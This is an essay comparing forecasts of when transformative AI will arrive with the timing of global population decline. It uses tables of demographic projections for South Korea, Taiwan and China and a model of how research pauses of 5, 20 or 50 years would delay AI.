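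These forecasts have shifted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. Even in AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

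The November forecast relies heavily on that one assessment. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them draw on the same evidence from one company. But the forecast could be badly wrong and still not support Hanson on premise 6. If the superhuman researcher took ten times as long as the group expects, it would arrive in the late 2030s.

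Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an idea of how well people can predict this kind of progress. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure, measured on harder tasks, was 27 hours, close to her January guess.

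Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave more cautious dates in *My AI Opinions* a few months before METR's assessment. He put the chance of AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He also gave a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do them.

### Sceptical forecasts

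The economist John Quiggin likens superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprints his review of a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, because he thinks the review already answered most of what people now claim. His warning about enthusiasts is fair, but past failed predictions are weaker evidence once systems can do much of what people predicted. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

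Other sceptics expect AI to be powerful but slow to change the economy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless something like self-improving AI causes a break. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Charles Jones, whose models produced the Empty Planet result, takes a similar view of the next few years. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, argues that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects across the whole economy as well as in research. He still expects AI to transform the economy over decades, and if it eventually removed nearly all these bottlenecks, growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. After finishing the article, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

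Most of these sceptics could be right without premise 6 being true, because even if transformative AI takes decades to arrive, that is soon by the standards of population change.

Acemoglu is otherwise an optimist about low birth rates, but his forecast for AI is the one that most helps Hanson's case. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes his estimate from late 2024 that over the next ten years AI would be ready to take over, or heavily assist with, about 5 per cent of jobs. That is half a per cent a year, about half the pace needed to offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year. If research were automated as slowly as Acemoglu expected for jobs in general, and the pace never increased, AI would not make up for the population decline. Programming, however, has already changed much faster than that.

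### Two calendars

Population changes slowly because people take so long to grow up. A child born in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051, so nearly everyone who will do research before then is already alive. Hanson told Manifold that the number of babies born each year peaked in 2016. If so, the number of 25-year-olds in the world will keep growing until about 2041.

| Year | Population | AI |
|---|---|---|
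| 2027 | | Superhuman AI researcher likely, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| 2034 | | Even odds of AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, in *My AI Opinions* |
| About 2041 | Number of 25-year-olds peaks | |
| 2045 | | 75% chance of the same AI |
| 2051 | Children born in 2026 turn 25 | |
| About 2056 | Earliest forecast of the population peak | |
| Mid-2080s | UN forecast of the peak | |
| About 2116 | Half the peak population, if it peaks in 2056 and halves every 60 years | |
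| About 2150 | | Hanson's older median for human-level AI |

Hanson told Manifold that the problem will play out over forty years to a century, and that in twenty years people might look back and laugh at the worry. But three-quarters of Alexander's probability falls within twenty years of 2026. Progress in AI would have to stall for something like half a century, not merely disappoint, for a shrinking population to determine whether transformative AI ever arrives.

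### What could cause so long a stall

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and if investors lost confidence for long, companies would build data centres more slowly. Past crashes suggest a delay of years. American technology shares took about 15 years to return to their 2000 peak, but internet use grew throughout. AI research has also had slumps, including one after the boom Hanson joined in 1984. None of these lasted anywhere near fifty years, and researchers kept what they had learned.

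Shortages of chips and electricity are more likely to slow progress. Alexander expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028 and thinks this might slow progress more than people assume. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. AI companies can't keep multiplying their computing power every few years, as they do now. But even if growth fell to 10 per cent a year, the total would still rise more than a hundredfold in half a century.

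*Dueling Lines*, a forum post, argues that the population decline could itself cause the shortage. The supply chain for advanced chips spans many countries. If ageing societies stopped trading with each other, no country could produce enough chips and power to build human-level AI. If human-level AI came first, it would do the work of the missing people and the problem would go away. The post criticises AI forecasters for leaving births out of their models, and people who worry about births for ignoring AI.

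The argument about chips is right that the outcome depends on whether transformative AI arrives before the decline. But it gives little reason to expect trade to collapse in the next twenty or thirty years, when most of the people who run the chip supply chain will still be of working age. A war over Taiwan could interrupt chip production much sooner than low fertility could. Even after such a war, rebuilding would probably take only about a decade, because other countries have some of the factories and most of the knowledge.

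Regulation could delay AI for longer. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. But other countries kept building them, and a halt to AI would have to cover every country able to develop it. It would also have to last for decades while computers got cheaper. Alexander thinks that even if the American government wanted a pause, talks with China would have only a 15 per cent chance of producing a good one. He also notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

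### Engineers in South Korea, Taiwan and China

If low fertility were going to hold AI back soon, it would do so in East Asia, which makes most advanced chips and has the world's lowest birth rates. In the Mercatus Center's *Jesus Fernandez-Villaverde on Demographic Trends, Recent Macroeconomic Developments*, Fernández-Villaverde treats South Korea as an early warning, which he reckons is about forty years ahead of the rest of the world in demographic decline. Without mass immigration, he says, it is on a path to lose 80 per cent of its people in a century.

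Official birth figures show roughly how many people will reach the age of 25 in each country, ignoring migration and early deaths.

| | 25-year-olds in 2026 | In 2040 | In 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 560,000 | 438,000 | 230,000 |
| Taiwan | 260,000 | 214,000 | 136,000 |
| China | 17.0 million | 16.6 million | 9.0 million |

The steep part of the fall in new workers comes in the 2040s. By 2040, their number is down by about a fifth in South Korea and Taiwan and hardly at all in China. By 2048, it is down by nearly half in China and Taiwan and by more than half in South Korea.

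Chipmakers need only a small part of each generation. If South Korea's chip industry hired 10,000 young engineers a year, it would be hiring the equivalent of 1.8 per cent of today's 25-year-olds and 4.3 per cent of those in 2048. Firms would have to pay more to hire them away from other work, but chips are valuable enough to justify it. They could also hire foreigners, keep older engineers on, or build factories abroad, as Taiwan's largest chipmaker has done in the United States and Japan.

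In China, better education will outweigh the shortage of young people for some time. Hsu pointed out on Manifold that only about 4 or 5 per cent of young Chinese used to get a college-level education, while 50 or 60 per cent do now. The workers replacing retirees therefore have far more training, and he expects China's skilled workforce to keep getting stronger for about twenty years. After that, he said, "the bottom could fall out". At today's rates, about 5 million of the 9 million 25-year-olds in 2048 would still be graduates.

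A shortage of engineers could become serious in the 2040s and 2050s, sooner than the world population peak suggests. It would matter for AI development only if AI still needed decades of work by then and had not begun to replace engineers.

### Pauses of 5, 20 and 50 years

Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that policies to slow AI down will "only make it harder to make this deadline". Many people who expect AI soon want such policies. Lifland and colleagues, for example, think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

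Hanson's model lets us compare how much different pauses would delay AI. Suppose all work on AI stops today for 5, 20 or 50 years, while other innovation continues but doesn't help AI. Suppose also that population peaks in 30 years and then halves every 60 years. The last three columns show how many calendar years from now AI arrives, depending on how many years' worth of innovation it still needs.

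| Length of pause | Innovation left afterwards | AI needs 5 years' worth | AI needs 25 | AI needs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 5 | 25 | 63 |
| 5 years | 68 | 10 | 30 | 78 |
| 20 years | 53 | 25 | 51 | 208 |
| 50 years | 29 | 61 | 195 | Never |

A five-year pause delays AI by about five years unless AI is still very far off. A twenty-year pause is also tolerable if AI is close. But if AI needs 50 years' worth of work, a twenty-year pause delays it by almost a century and a half, because researchers would do most of the work after the population peak. A fifty-year pause would set AI back a great deal unless it is nearly finished. Hanson is therefore right about long pauses, but he is wrong to imply that every slowdown seriously reduces the chance of meeting the deadline.

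The table also overstates the harm of pauses, because chips would probably keep improving during a halt to AI research and developers could then catch up faster. If countries devoted more of their people to research, every row would show more innovation left.

People who want a pause mostly want it because they think dangerous AI is near. If they are right, a few years' delay barely affects Hanson's race between AI and population decline. A pause would do far more harm if AI still needs half a century of work, but there would also be much less reason to begin one now.

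A short delay could make AI much safer. Alexander thinks the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent safety team that had years to work than with a mediocre one in a hurry. Even if the true difference is only two percentage points, that reduction in risk would outweigh the five-year delay in the table, as long as AI is at most a few decades away.

*Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came* (Smith, 2026) takes a more fatalistic view of the gamble, summed up in its subtitle: "We had to roll the dice one more time." Smith describes walking in 2023 through a Tokyo neighbourhood famous for its youth culture and seeing grey hair everywhere. Ageing is a good reason to want AI eventually, but on these figures it doesn't justify refusing a five-year delay.

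The greater danger is that governments could keep extending a five-year pause, because the risks that justified it would still be there and an older electorate might prefer the status quo. A long enough pause would also scatter the teams that build large models, and some of their knowledge would be lost, as happened with Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads. Governments could reduce these risks by letting safety research continue during the pause, which would keep many of the same people in practice, and by agreeing in advance on the conditions for resuming development.
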